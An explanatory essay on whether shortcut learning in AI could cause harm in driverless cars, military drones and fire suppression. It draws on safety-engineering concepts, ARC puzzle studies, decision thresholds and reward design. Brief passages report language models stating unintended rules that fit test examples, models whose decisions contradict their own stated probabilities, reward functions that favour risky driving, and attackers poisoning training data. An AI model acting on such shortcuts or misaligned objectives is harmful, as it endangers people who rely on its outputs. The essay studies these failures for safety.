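# Whether AI that relies on shortcuts could cause harm in self-driving cars, military drones and fire suppression

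## The question and the argument behind it

In machine learning, engineers build software by supplying examples instead of writing out rules, and a training program adjusts the software until its answers fit the examples. A known weakness of this method is that the software may give right answers for a reason its designers did not intend, and go wrong once that reason stops holding. Researchers call such a reason a shortcut. *Artificial Intelligence Takes Shortcuts Too* (2025), a plain-language account, gives the example of a program that recognises animals in photographs by the background. This does no harm in a photo album. The question is whether the same weakness could injure people when the software controls a vehicle, a weapon or a fire-extinguishing system, and what evidence would settle the matter.

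Three invented cases give the question some substance.

A driverless car is travelling along a city street at 50 km/h when a man pushing a loaded handcart steps out from between two parked vans. The car can brake or swerve into the next lane. In the training recordings, people on the roadway were nearly always at marked crossings, so the software learned to rely partly on the painted stripes to identify pedestrians. This stretch of road has no stripes, so the software labels the man and his cart as debris, and the car brakes too late.

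A military drone could learn to identify army trucks by their camouflage netting if most of the trucks in its training photographs were under netting. It could then mistake a farmer's lorry parked under shade cloth for an army truck, endangering the family loading it.

A plant room holds electrical switchgear and a bank of carbon dioxide cylinders. The gas puts out a fire by displacing the air, and it will suffocate anyone who stays in the room. A camera and a trained program control the release. All the training footage of fires showed flickering orange light in dim rooms, so the program learned to classify that light as fire. One evening a technician welds a bracket with the main lights off, and the program reports a fire. The program can also miss a real fire. A cable smouldering under bright lights gives off grey smoke without any flicker, so the program does not release the gas.

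Arnold and Toner also argued from hypothetical scenarios in *AI Accidents*, a policy brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Such scenarios can show how several factors could combine to cause an accident, but they are not evidence that this ever happens.

### How a system learns from examples

In supervised learning, a standard method for image recognition, every example comes with its right answer, or label, such as "pedestrian" for a picture of one. The software starts out as a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. The training program repeatedly runs the examples through this function, measures the errors with a formula called a loss function, and changes the numbers to reduce the loss. No one ever writes down what a pedestrian is. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a consensus study from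 the leading scientific advisory body in the United States, points out that a conventional component has a written specification, while a learned component has only its training examples.

Engineers normally hold back some of the labelled examples as a test set and score the finished software on them. A good score shows that the software has done more than memorise its training pictures. But the test set usually comes from the same collection as the training set, so both contain the same coincidences. If the army trucks are under netting in both sets, a rule that detects netting will get a perfect score. The National Academies add that even a loss of zero on the training data guarantees nothing about how the system will perform on new images after deployment. Mathematical bounds on the error exist, but they rest on assumptions that do not hold in practice.

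### Terms from safety engineering

The National Academies define a safety-critical system as an engineered one "whose failure or malfunction can result in physical harm" to people, property or the environment. The common types they list include collision avoidance in cars, missile guidance, and fire detection and suppression, so all three invented cases are on the list or close to something on it.

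The word "malfunction" can mislead here, because nothing in the three cases is broken. The cameras work, and the software computes exactly the function that training produced. The International Organization for Standardization has one series of standards for electrical and electronic faults in road vehicles and a separate standard, ISO (2022), for the "safety of the intended functionality". ISO (2022) covers hazards from equipment that has no fault but is still inadequate for the situation it meets, and it explicitly includes machine learning. Shortcuts are hazards of this kind, so an inspection that looks only for broken parts will miss them.

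Harm means injury to people or damage to their health, and in wider engineering usage also damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to injury. For example, carbon dioxide pouring into an occupied room is a hazard, and it causes harm if a technician inside falls unconscious. If he reaches the door in time, the hazard passes without harming him.

A safety function is an action that a system must take to prevent injury or damage, such as braking or shutting a valve. Lundteigen and Rausand (2018) divide such a function into sensors that measure, logic that determines whether to act, and final elements, such as brakes and valves, that carry out the action. Their division appears in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their course on safety-critical systems at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. In the invented cases, machine learning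 supplies the logic. An event that requires the function to act is called a demand. AIChE's *CCPS Process Safety Glossary*, a reference for chemical engineers, describes a demand as "an opportunity to act, and thus, to fail".

A safety function can fail by not acting when it is needed, called a missed demand, or by acting when it is not, called a false activation. False activations can be dangerous too, though engineers have often treated them as the lesser problem. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, classes them as "safe failures", on the assumption that they leave the equipment in a safe state. This is usually fair for a pipeline valve, where a false activation means some lost production. But Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* gives the counterexample of an airbag that opens while the car is moving. It also describes false demands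 on fire systems, where a reflection of the sun or the flame of a welder's torch is mistaken for a fire.

The invented cases are more like the airbag than the valve, because neither kind of error is safe. Hard braking in fast traffic can cause a collision, and releasing gas in an occupied room can kill. Reducing one kind of error also tends to increase the other, whether the designer changes the hardware or the action threshold, which is the probability of danger above which the system acts. For example, two shut-off valves in a row, either of which can stop the flow, make a failure to stop it when needed less likely but roughly double the rate of needless closures.

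The vocabulary fits a weapon less well, because a weapon is meant to injure someone. For the drone, attacking the farmer's lorry counts as a false activation, and failing to break off an attack when civilians come into view counts as a missed demand.

### The four premises

The argument that shortcuts could cause harm has four premises.

1. A trained system can pass its tests by following a rule other than the intended one.
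2. In use, the system meets cases in which the two rules give different answers.
3. In some of these cases, the system's output decides whether people are hurt.
4. Nothing else stops the wrong output in time.

All four conditions must hold for the same event. If any one is missing, the AI may still rely on the shortcut, but the shortcut won't hurt anyone.

Safety engineers arrived at much the same structure without focusing on shortcuts. In ISO's cause-and-effect model, a "functional insufficiency" leads to hazardous vehicle behaviour when a "triggering condition" activates it. Harm follows only if someone is exposed to the hazard and nobody regains control. In one of the standard's examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes. This could cause a fatal crash if a lorry is close behind, but is only an annoyance on an empty road. The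 ISO model is broader than the four premises, however, because it also covers accidents that involve no shortcut, such as those caused by sensors with too short a range or gaps in specifications.

Different kinds of evidence bear on each premise, and it is easy to offer evidence for one as though it supported another.

The way to show that a system passes its tests by the wrong rule is to experiment on the trained system. The experimenter takes a system with a good test score and gives it inputs that separate the suspected cue from the real thing, such as army trucks without netting and netting without trucks. Accident reports are poor evidence of shortcuts because they record a wrong output but seldom the rule that produced it. An experiment that finds no shortcut doesn't rule one out, because an experimenter can only test for cues that someone has thought of. The National Academies say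 that learned components need testing for spurious correlations, but also that practical methods of preventing or even detecting such learning still need research.

Whether the two rules give different results in use depends on the world as much as on the software, for example on how many farmers in the valley use shade cloth or how often anyone welds in the plant room. Field records and trials under altered conditions can answer this. The National Academies describe a racing drone, trained by trial and error, that beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After the track was changed slightly, human champions beat the drone easily. A high level of skill can therefore depend closely on the conditions of training. The example does not show what rule the drone was following, so it supports the second premise better than the first. Designers can make the second premise less likely to hold, for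 instance by confining a car to mapped streets in dry daylight.

The evidence for the claim that the output determines whether people are hurt comes from wiring diagrams and accident investigations. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to the National Academies, drawing on the federal investigation, the perception system switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object", which delayed the braking. So an error in learned perception has already contributed to a death, though the unstable labels alone do not establish that a shortcut caused the error.

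The last premise concerns the safeguards around the learned component, such as a second sensor, a mechanical interlock or a person ready to switch it off. ISO gives the example of a highway assistant that steers while the driver supervises, with a camera to check that the driver is paying attention. For harm to occur, the car must take a wrong path, the driver must be inattentive, and the camera must fail to notice in time. This combination is unlikely if the three failures are independent, which, as Lundteigen and Rausand stress, models of layered protection assume. If low sun dazzles the road camera, the driver and the cabin camera at once, the three layers give little more protection than one. Judging the protection therefore requires evidence of how the layers fail together, which separate tests of each layer will not provide.

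### Could, often, and should not

The conclusion of the argument comes in three strengths, and people who disagree about shortcuts are quite often arguing about different ones.

The weakest claim is that shortcuts could cause harm. A single event in which all four premises held is enough to prove it. Demonstrating each premise in a different system only makes the claim plausible, because the four might never hold together. Perhaps the systems with the worst shortcuts are ones that nobody connects to a brake or a valve. Plausibility is usually reason enough for a designer to investigate, but it does not justify saying that shortcuts have caused harm.

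To say that shortcuts *often* cause harm, one needs rates. The basic formula in Lundteigen and Rausand is

hazardous event frequency = probability of failure on demand × demand rate.

If a plant room has a fire once in 20 years and its fire suppression system misses one fire in a hundred, the system misses an average of 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 fires a year, or one every 2,000 years. Across 10,000 such rooms, that is five missed fires a year. Whether this counts as "often" depends on whether one owns a single room or regulates all of them.

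The same reasoning extends to the whole chain. Take a fleet of cars that share a shortcut, and let them meet an obstacle in the road a million times a year. Suppose the shortcut and the intended rule disagree in one of every thousand encounters, that one in fifty of those disagreements endangers a person, and that the other safeguards fail one time in ten. Then

1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/50 × 1/10 = 2 injuries a year.

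If the safeguards miss the same cases as the software, the last factor becomes 1 and the answer becomes 20. The figures are made up, but the answer does depend on whether the two fail in the same cases. Each factor has to be a probability *given* the ones before it, so the last one should be the safeguards' failure rate in the cases where the software fails, not their average failure rate.

The National Academies note that companies have reported more than 3,000 crashes under a 2021 US order on self-driving vehicles. Without the distance driven, this count cannot be converted into a crash rate, and it includes crashes with every sort of cause. The National Academies also compare the 97.0 percent accuracy of a 2019 vision model on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with an error rate of one in a billion, which they give as a common baseline for safety-critical systems.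 The gap is enormous, and they are surely right that better learning alone will not close it. But misclassifying a photograph is not in itself a hazard, so we can infer very little from the model's 3 percent error rate about how many people a car would hit.

The strongest claim is that such systems should not be used. Establishing it requires comparing the learned system with whatever would do the job instead. ISO allows a manufacturer to derive its acceptance criterion from traffic statistics, such as one accident in a given number of kilometres. The risk that society will tolerate also varies with the setting. For airline jets, the fatality risk in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights, which the National Academies equate to one fatal accident in about 25,000 years of daily flying. They note that a different standard would apply to the same aircraft in military service.

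The alternative to the driverless car is a human driver, who might also have hit the man with the handcart. The alternative to the drone may be a soldier looking at the same valley on a screen, or no attack at all. In the plant room, the alternative may be a simple heat detector, which doesn't use flickering light and so would probably ignore the welder. But it also gives no alarm until heat from the smouldering cable reaches it. To choose between the two systems, the owner needs to know how often each would miss a fire or activate falsely in that room, and to estimate how many people each would hurt.

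## What a shortcut is and what it means to lack an abstraction

The argument starts from the premise that a trained system can pass its tests by following a rule its designers did not intend. Checking this requires a way to distinguish that rule from the intended one, since both give the same answers on the test data.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem with a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the shapes in the same positions. When the shapes appeared in other places, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to go by location.

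A decision rule, in this context, is any fixed relationship between the picture that goes in and the answer that comes out. Geirhos and colleagues sort such rules into four classes according to the tests they pass:

| Rule | Training pictures | New pictures from the same source | Pictures from a different source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | fails | fails | fails |
| Overfitted | passes | fails | fails |
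| Shortcut | passes | passes | fails |
| Intended | passes | passes | passes |

Answering "star" whenever the picture contains a white pixel is a useless rule, since moons have white pixels too. An overfitted rule amounts to memorising the training pictures, and it fails on an ordinary test set. A shortcut becomes apparent only after a distribution shift, when the conditions of use differ from those in which the training and test data were collected. Moving the driverless car to a street without painted crossings is such a shift.

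A shifted test rules out only the shortcuts that fail under that shift, so passing one does not prove that a rule is the intended one. The moons in the toy example were also smaller than the stars, so a network could have told them apart by counting white pixels. Moving the shapes would not expose that rule, but varying their size would.

The intended rule is the rule the designers meant the system to learn. Geirhos and colleagues concede that what counts as the intended rule depends on who is judging, and that nobody can write it down for complex problems, which is why people use machine learning for them. Designers can usually say what the system should do in a given case, such as brake for the man with the handcart, without being able to state the rule.

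*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) defines a shortcut as a model basing its decisions on a spurious correlation. A correlation between a feature and the correct answer is spurious if the system receives the feature but doesn't need it to solve the task in the intended way. Even a perfect correlation can be spurious, because the definition doesn't depend on the correlation's strength. Which features are relevant depends on the task. Painted stripes are irrelevant to recognizing a person but relevant to finding a crossing.

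Steinmann and colleagues also distinguish two origins of spurious correlations. Some exist in the world, such as people crossing the road more often at crossings. Others come from how someone collected the data, as when all the photographs of army trucks come from one exercise where the trucks were under netting. A fairer sample would remove the link with netting, but the link with crossings would remain, so the designers would have to seek out examples of people crossing elsewhere.

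The two definitions do not always agree. Geirhos and colleagues describe a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which standard networks classify as an elephant. Texture is a real property of animals, but the networks use it as if it alone defined the animal. Similarly, the program that relies on flickering light in the plant room misses the smouldering cable, yet one could argue that it takes no shortcut, because many flames do flicker and flicker is therefore a relevant feature. The behavioural definition is more useful for safety purposes because it counts both cases as shortcuts. Under this definition, a shortcut is a decision rule that gives right answers on the training and test data but fails where its answers differ from those of the intended rule.

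### Errors that have other causes

Random camera noise may spoil one frame and leave the next one clear, so a car that compares ten frames can correct most such errors. A shortcut that relies on road stripes is likely to produce the same wrong answer in all ten frames if the road has no stripes.

Adversarial vulnerability means that someone can force an error by making a small, calculated change to the input, sometimes one too small for a person to see. A shortcut can cause errors without an attacker, as with the man with the handcart, who is not trying to fool anyone. But an attacker who knows about a shortcut can exploit it. Steinmann and colleagues also mention data poisoning, in which an attacker plants a spurious correlation in the training data.

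A system can also fail because it has seen too few examples. If its training set has eight pictures of handcarts, it will probably recognise handcarts badly whichever features it uses. More pictures from the same source will help with this, but they will not remove a shortcut, because they contain the same coincidence. Geirhos and colleagues note that even large real-world datasets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts. Pictures that break the coincidence, such as pictures of people crossing the road where there are no stripes, are more useful for removing a shortcut.

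### Why training favours the easier cue

Since the examples carry only labels, the training program will use any feature that reduces the loss. Steinmann and colleagues give several reasons why this often leads to a shortcut. Networks tend to learn simple patterns first, and painted stripes are simpler than the many shapes and postures of people. The relevant features may also be noisier than the spurious ones, so that the shortcut predicts the training labels better. And a very large network can memorise the few training examples that the shortcut gets wrong, after which learning anything else would barely reduce the loss. The network's design also affects which features it can use. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, could not have used location to tell stars from moons.

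Suppose, for example, that a car's software must classify objects on the road as people or debris. The rule "person if there are stripes, debris if there are none" is right in 98 percent of the training and test cases. Judging by shape and movement is right in only 95 percent, because the camera is imperfect. Training will favour the stripe rule because it makes fewer errors. The car then goes into service in a district where the stripe rule is right only 60 percent of the time. Out of every 10,000 objects, it now gets 4,000 wrong instead of 200. Judging by shape and movement would still get about 500 wrong, provided that they are as easy to see there as before.

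Real networks usually combine several cues. The overall error rate is then

error = P(cue right) × error when cue is right + P(cue wrong) × error when cue is wrong.

Here are three imaginary programs, the last of which has a better camera:

| Program relies on | Errors when stripes are right | Errors when stripes are wrong | Errors on the test set | Errors in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes only | 0% | 100% | 2.0% | 40.0% |
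| Stripes and shape | 1% | 50% | 2.0% | 20.6% |
| Shape only | 2% | 2% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

All three programs score 98 percent on the test set, so the score doesn't show which is safe to deploy. An engineer could tell them apart by separately scoring the cases without the coincidence, but a test set of 10,000 objects contains only 200 of these, and the engineer must first suspect that the stripes matter. Even then, the error rate does not separate missed demands from false activations.

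### Abstraction and the ConceptARC experiment

An abstraction is a general concept that covers cases which look different but call for the same response. For example, "road closed to traffic" covers a row of cones, a police officer with a raised hand and a flooded underpass. A system without this abstraction may learn to stop for cones and for police officers separately, but still drive into the water. Lacking an abstraction is not quite the same fault as relying on a shortcut, since the system may have no rule for floods. But a system that lacks the general concept can rely only on surface features, which makes shortcuts more likely.

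Researchers have mostly studied abstraction in AI with puzzles. The best known are in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver must work out the transformation and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC is a simpler collection built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "above and below".

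Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, tested the AI models o3 (OpenAI), Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) and Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) on the 480 ConceptARC tasks. The models received each task both as text, with a digit for each colour, and as an image. They had to produce the finished grid and state the rule in words. The researchers then judged whether each stated rule was the intended one, an unintended one that fits the examples without capturing the concept, or incorrect. They compared the results with answers that an earlier study collected from people, who saw the tasks as images.

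These are the results with a medium amount of reasoning and with permission to write and run Python code:

| | Correct grids, text | Correct grids, images | Correct text grids with an unintended or incorrect rule | Image tasks with the intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 27.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 27.6% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 18.6% | 14.4% |

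People got 73 percent of the grids right, but for about 7 percent of those correct grids they gave an unintended or incorrect rule. On text, o3 scored slightly higher than people but gave such rules nearly four times as often.

Some of the unintended rules are clear shortcuts. In one "above and below" task, o3 chose between two colours by which had the higher digit. The digits are arbitrary labels, so this worked in both examples only by coincidence. In another task, Claude had to find the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. It picked the colour with the lowest density, meaning the one whose cells filled the smallest share of the box around them. That rule fits the examples and would have passed every test grid for the task, but it would fail on a stack whose bottom shape was dense.

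The true gap between people and o3 is uncertain. About 19 percent of the rules that people gave with correct grids were unclear or missing. If all of these were unintended or incorrect, which is unlikely, the human figure would rise from 7 to 26 percent, almost the same as o3's. People also saw coloured images, and might have noticed patterns in the digits too if they had worked from text. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this.

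A stated rule also does not directly show how a model reached its answer. The stated rules matched the models' grids in more than 90 percent of cases, which is good evidence that the rules are related to what the models did. But when the researchers ran 48 of the tests three times, only a little over half of the rules received the same classification each time. The experiment therefore shows that these models often gave right answers with the wrong rule, but not that any model has one fixed rule for a given task.

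With images, by contrast, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid, frequently because they had misread the size of the grid or the position of an object. A score can therefore understate how well a model has grasped an abstraction, as well as overstate it when the model uses a shortcut.

### Whether newer models have outgrown the problem

The three models in the experiment are now old, and their successors are much better at these puzzles. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set of grid puzzles, and at least two members of the public solved each one without training, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results*, the scoreboard of the foundation that runs these tests, listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8 percent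 on ARC-AGI-2 and 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 94.2 and 99.09 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 93.8 and 97.72 percent. Earlier models did far worse on the games. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

These results refute any claim that AI systems in general cannot form abstractions. The way the models play is further evidence. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how GPT-6 Astra wrote each game's mechanics as logical rules in a compact notation of its own. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of the levels. It is hard to see how a model could do this in unfamiliar games by relying only on coincidences in its training data.

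But a score still measures only outcomes. A correct answer shows that the model's rule, whatever it was, works for that puzzle. A high score over many varied puzzles rules out many simple shortcuts, but it does not show that the model used the intended concept each time. In a preliminary test, Beger and colleagues found a sign that GPT-5.2, a more recent model than the three in their main experiment, did not always do so. They replaced the digits in the puzzles with symbols such as "?" and "#", which should make no difference to someone who understands the puzzle. In two runs on ARC-AGI-1, the original version of the test, the model's score fell from 77.2 to 63.2 percent and from 80.8 to 67.1 percent. On ARC-AGI-2 it fell from about 23 to about 15 percent on average. GPT-6.2's score on the standard version does not show whether it would have a similar drop, so that would have to be tested.

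Scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that carried forward only the notes the model saved, and 99.9 percent with one that also preserved the model's earlier reasoning. Neither harness changes what the model learned in training. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol.

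Testing the same rule many times makes a score more informative. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) created 1,600 new tasks with ten test grids each. The best openly available model they tried, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one of the ten grids in 93 percent of the tasks, but all ten in only 23 percent. A benchmark with one test grid per task would have given it credit for many rules that fail on other grids. Some of these failures are probably slips, though, because a model that knew the right rule but made a mistake on one grid in ten would get all ten right only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 percent of the time.

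Mondorf and colleagues also found evidence for abstraction in the same model. Tasks that required the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, tended to produce similar internal activity. Two tasks with the same operation produced more similar activity than two with different operations 73.4 percent of the time, where chance would give 50 percent, and 71.6 percent of the time after the researchers controlled for how similar the grids looked. They caution that this is a correlation and does not show that the model uses these representations to solve the tasks.

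### From large models to networks on board

A car or drone must usually run its perception software on its own computer within a fraction of a second. The networks it uses are much smaller than the models at the top of the ARC Prize table. Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 cost nearly $19,000, which gives some idea of the difference.

The success of the largest models therefore does not carry over to these networks, or even to the smaller language models in the same table. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.82 percent on ARC-AGI-3, while Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7 percent and 2.55 percent respectively. An engineer who wants to know whether a pedestrian detector has a general concept of a person has to test that detector.

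The failures of large models don't directly show how other systems fail either. The 27 percent for o3 can't be used to estimate how often a pedestrian detector relies on shortcuts, because the detector does a different task and learned from labelled images instead of working out a new rule from a few examples.

Among these puzzle studies, the closest evidence on small networks comes from Mondorf and colleagues, who trained two from scratch, the Tiny Recursive Model (about 7 million adjustable numbers) and VARC (about 18 million). With three examples per task, the Tiny Recursive Model solved 7.4 percent of the test grids and VARC solved 17.6 percent. The researchers suspected that three examples were too few to separate the real rule from partial rules and shortcuts, so they trained VARC again with 24 per task. It then solved 77.4 percent of the same test grids, and in 58.3 percent of the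 tasks it solved all ten. That was better than any of the much larger models in the study, although those had seen only three examples per task.

So a small network doesn't have to rely on shortcuts. Given enough varied examples of a rule, it can apply the rule to new cases quite reliably. But VARC had trained on every task it was tested on, and the new examples came from a program that could generate as many variations as needed, whereas nobody can generate every way a road might be closed. Performance can also fall on harder puzzles. According to ARC Prize, the Tiny Recursive Model scored about 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 but only about 8 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

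The mechanism does carry over. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated it in a network of just three layers, and many of their other examples come from image classifiers, which are closer to a vehicle's perception software than any language model is. One of these classifiers detected pneumonia in X-rays partly by recognising which hospital had taken them, for instance from a metal token on the scan. It did well at those hospitals and surprisingly badly at new ones. Shortcuts can arise in the same way when driving software learns by imitating people or when target recognition software picks up on the background. Measuring how often these systems fail this way requires evidence from the systems themselves.

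### The objection that people use shortcuts too

People and animals also learn rules that their teachers did not intend. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint. The rats had seemed to be telling subtle colours apart, although rats have poor colour vision. A student who memorises a chapter the night before a multiple-choice exam may get a better grade than one who understands the subject. People also recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings, so they evidently use context.

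All this supports the premise that a learning system can pass its tests by using the wrong rule. It also counts against disqualifying a machine for any use of shortcuts, since that standard would rule out every human driver too. The important questions are how often the shortcuts fail and what happens when they do, and there are reasons to expect people and machines to differ on both.

People seem to depend on context less than neural networks do. Geirhos and colleagues cite studies in which people's answers suffered much less when the usual context was missing. A driver used to seeing pedestrians at crossings may react a little late to a man with a handcart in the middle of the block, but will rarely mistake him for debris.

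Tests designed for people work less well for software. A driving examiner can reasonably assume that a learner who stops at a barrier would also stop at a flooded underpass, because the learner has a lifetime of experience with roads and water. A program that stops at the same barrier may have learned only what barriers look like, so passing the test is weaker evidence that it would stop at the underpass.

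Drivers have different bad habits, but every car with the same software has the same shortcut. A scene that only one driver in a thousand would misjudge could therefore put every car in a fleet at risk. The fleet could still have fewer accidents on average, because alcohol and fatigue don't affect software. But a single unusual scene, such as a new style of road barrier, could cause the same accident in many places before anyone can correct the software.

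## How a learned system comes to trade one harm against another

A shortcut can give the program in the plant room a wrong estimate of danger, but a separate rule determines whether that estimate is high enough to release the gas. Camera footage rarely shows with certainty whether there is a fire, so any such rule will sometimes release gas when there is no fire and sometimes withhold it when there is one. Moving the threshold for release makes one error less common and the other more common. Any threshold therefore sets how much of one harm is accepted to reduce the other, even if nobody chose that amount.

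### The action threshold

Let p be the probability that there is a fire, and suppose the owner of the room has put a number on how bad each outcome would be.

| | Hold the gas | Release the gas |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | m | r |
| No fire | 0 | f |

A missed fire causes a loss m, and a false activation causes a loss f. Even a correct release causes a loss r, because the fire does some damage before the gas puts it out and someone has to refill the cylinders.

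Holding the gas has an expected loss of p·m. Releasing it has an expected loss of p·r + (1 − p)·f. The program should therefore release when

p·m > p·r + (1 − p)·f.

Collecting the terms in p gives p·(f + m − r) > f, so when m is greater than r,

action threshold = f / (f + m − r).

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the general version of this rule and points out that multiplying every loss by the same positive number changes no decision. The owner therefore only needs to say how many times worse a fire is than a needless release, not what a fire costs in dollars.

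If m = 10, r = 1 and f = 1 for an empty room, the threshold is 1/(1 + 10 − 1) = 0.10. The program should therefore release the gas at any probability above 10 percent, although about nine in ten releases close to that level would be needless. The same reasoning is familiar in medicine. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a low probability can count as high risk if missing the disease would do enough harm.

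If a technician is in the room, a missed fire is worse than before, so m is now 50. The gas may kill the technician whether or not there is a fire, so r and f are both 100. Releasing the gas then has an expected loss of 100 at every value of p. Holding has an expected loss of 50p, which is at most 50, so no probability of fire justifies a release. This is an instance of Elkan's rule that an option is never worth choosing if another has a smaller loss in every case.

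The result depends on the numbers, which are invented. If the fire were much deadlier than the gas, say m = 200, there would again be a threshold, at 100/(100 + 200 − 100) = 0.50.

### One threshold for two rooms

A program that cannot represent "someone is inside" will apply the threshold of 0.10 to both rooms, so if it correctly puts the probability of fire at 0.30, it will release the gas in both. In the empty room, releasing the gas has an expected loss of 1 and holding it has an expected loss of 3. With the technician inside, releasing it has an expected loss of 100 and holding it has an expected loss of 15.

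No single threshold works for both the empty room and the occupied one, even if the designer bases it on average losses. If someone is inside 5 percent of the time, the average losses are m = 12 and r = f = 5.95, which gives a threshold of about 0.50. At a probability of 0.30, the program would now leave an empty room to burn, and at 0.60 it would still release gas on the technician.

The averages are also calculated as if people were as likely to be present during a false alarm as during a real fire. That is wrong for the welder, because he is always in the room when his torch triggers the program.

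### Thresholds that nobody chose

Standard learning algorithms are designed to get as many answers right as possible. Elkan points out that this implies a threshold of 0.5 when there are two possible answers. In the plant room, that would mean treating a needless release and the damage that a release prevents as equally bad. For the empty room, where the threshold is 0.10, the program would not respond to any fire it rated between 10 and 50 percent likely.

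*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) measured the rate at which language models trade one harm against another in medical triage, a rate nobody had chosen. It built on an earlier test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, which had recognised only 48 percent of emergencies and needlessly sent about 10 percent of the other cases to an emergency department. The researchers gave the same written cases to several language models, including GPT-5-mini, which reportedly ran the service. They asked each model for the probability of an emergency in one query and for a recommendation in another. From the two sets of answers, they worked out the probability at which each model began to recommend emergency care, and hence how much more heavily it weighed a missed emergency than a needless referral.

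In the main set of 576 cases, the models gave a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency at least 95 percent of the time. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that missing an emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly half. Yamin and colleagues conclude that an unstated preference against referral explains much of the service's failure.

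That is probably only part of the explanation. If only the threshold had moved, needless referrals would normally have risen. They did not, so the instruction may also have made the model's decisions more consistent. The researchers also could not test the service itself. Their finding that the implied exchange rate varied with the model and the amount of reasoning is better supported because it comes from directly comparing each model's probabilities with its own decisions. A hospital that changes models may therefore change its triage policy without noticing.

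### Recognition, learned action and objective

A system can make a wrong release because it estimates the probability wrongly (a fault of recognition), responds wrongly to a correct probability (a fault of learned action), or weighs outcomes by the wrong losses (a fault of the objective).

The National Academies give an example of a recognition fault: a factory robot that mistakes a worker for an object it should move. The Uber car in Tempe had the same kind of fault and kept changing its classification of the pedestrian.

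How much a recognition fault matters depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.10, reporting a probability of 0.12 instead of 0.08 releases the gas, while reporting 0.50 instead of 0.95 doesn't change the decision. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026), a study of how training on feedback affects predictions, makes the same point and separates two kinds of damage. If a program exaggerates every probability but keeps the cases in the right order, an engineer can repair its decisions by choosing a new threshold, but this won't work if the order is wrong. A shortcut can easily put cases in the wrong order. The program that relies on flickering light might give the welder's torch a probability of 0.90 and the smouldering cable 0.05, so any threshold low enough to catch the cable will also release gas on the welder.

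Faults in how a system learned to act are harder to see, because many networks turn a camera image directly into an action without reporting a probability. Language models can report both a probability and an action. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tests six small models this way on cases from 20 datasets. In one case, a student has passed none of nine courses, and the model must decide whether to offer support. The penalty is 100 for needless support and 1,000 for failing to prevent a dropout, so the model should offer support if it puts the probability of dropout above 100/1,100, or about 0.09.

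When the models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. A model might put the risk of dropping out well above 9 percent and still withhold the support. Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut the contradictions to between 5 and 8 percent in three of the six models. Mentioning the costs also shifted the stated probabilities, though the evidence about the student had not changed, so the models did not always keep estimating the risk separate from deciding what to do about it. The study did not measure whether the stated probabilities were accurate. It shows that a learned system can act against its own estimate, but the rates are weak evidence of how often a network that controls a valve would do so.

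A system with a faulty objective may estimate the danger well but respond badly because its training rewarded the wrong thing. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) looks for such faults in published research on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as many points as it can. A formula called the reward function awards the points. The paper examines how each reward function would score a car that stays parked, one that completes its trip, and one that crashes halfway.

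Suppose a completed trip earns 100 points, a parked car earns none, and a trip with a crash loses 900. Driving scores higher on average than parking as long as the car completes more than nine trips in ten. If each trip is 10 km and crashes happen halfway, driving scores higher even when the car crashes almost once every 95 km.

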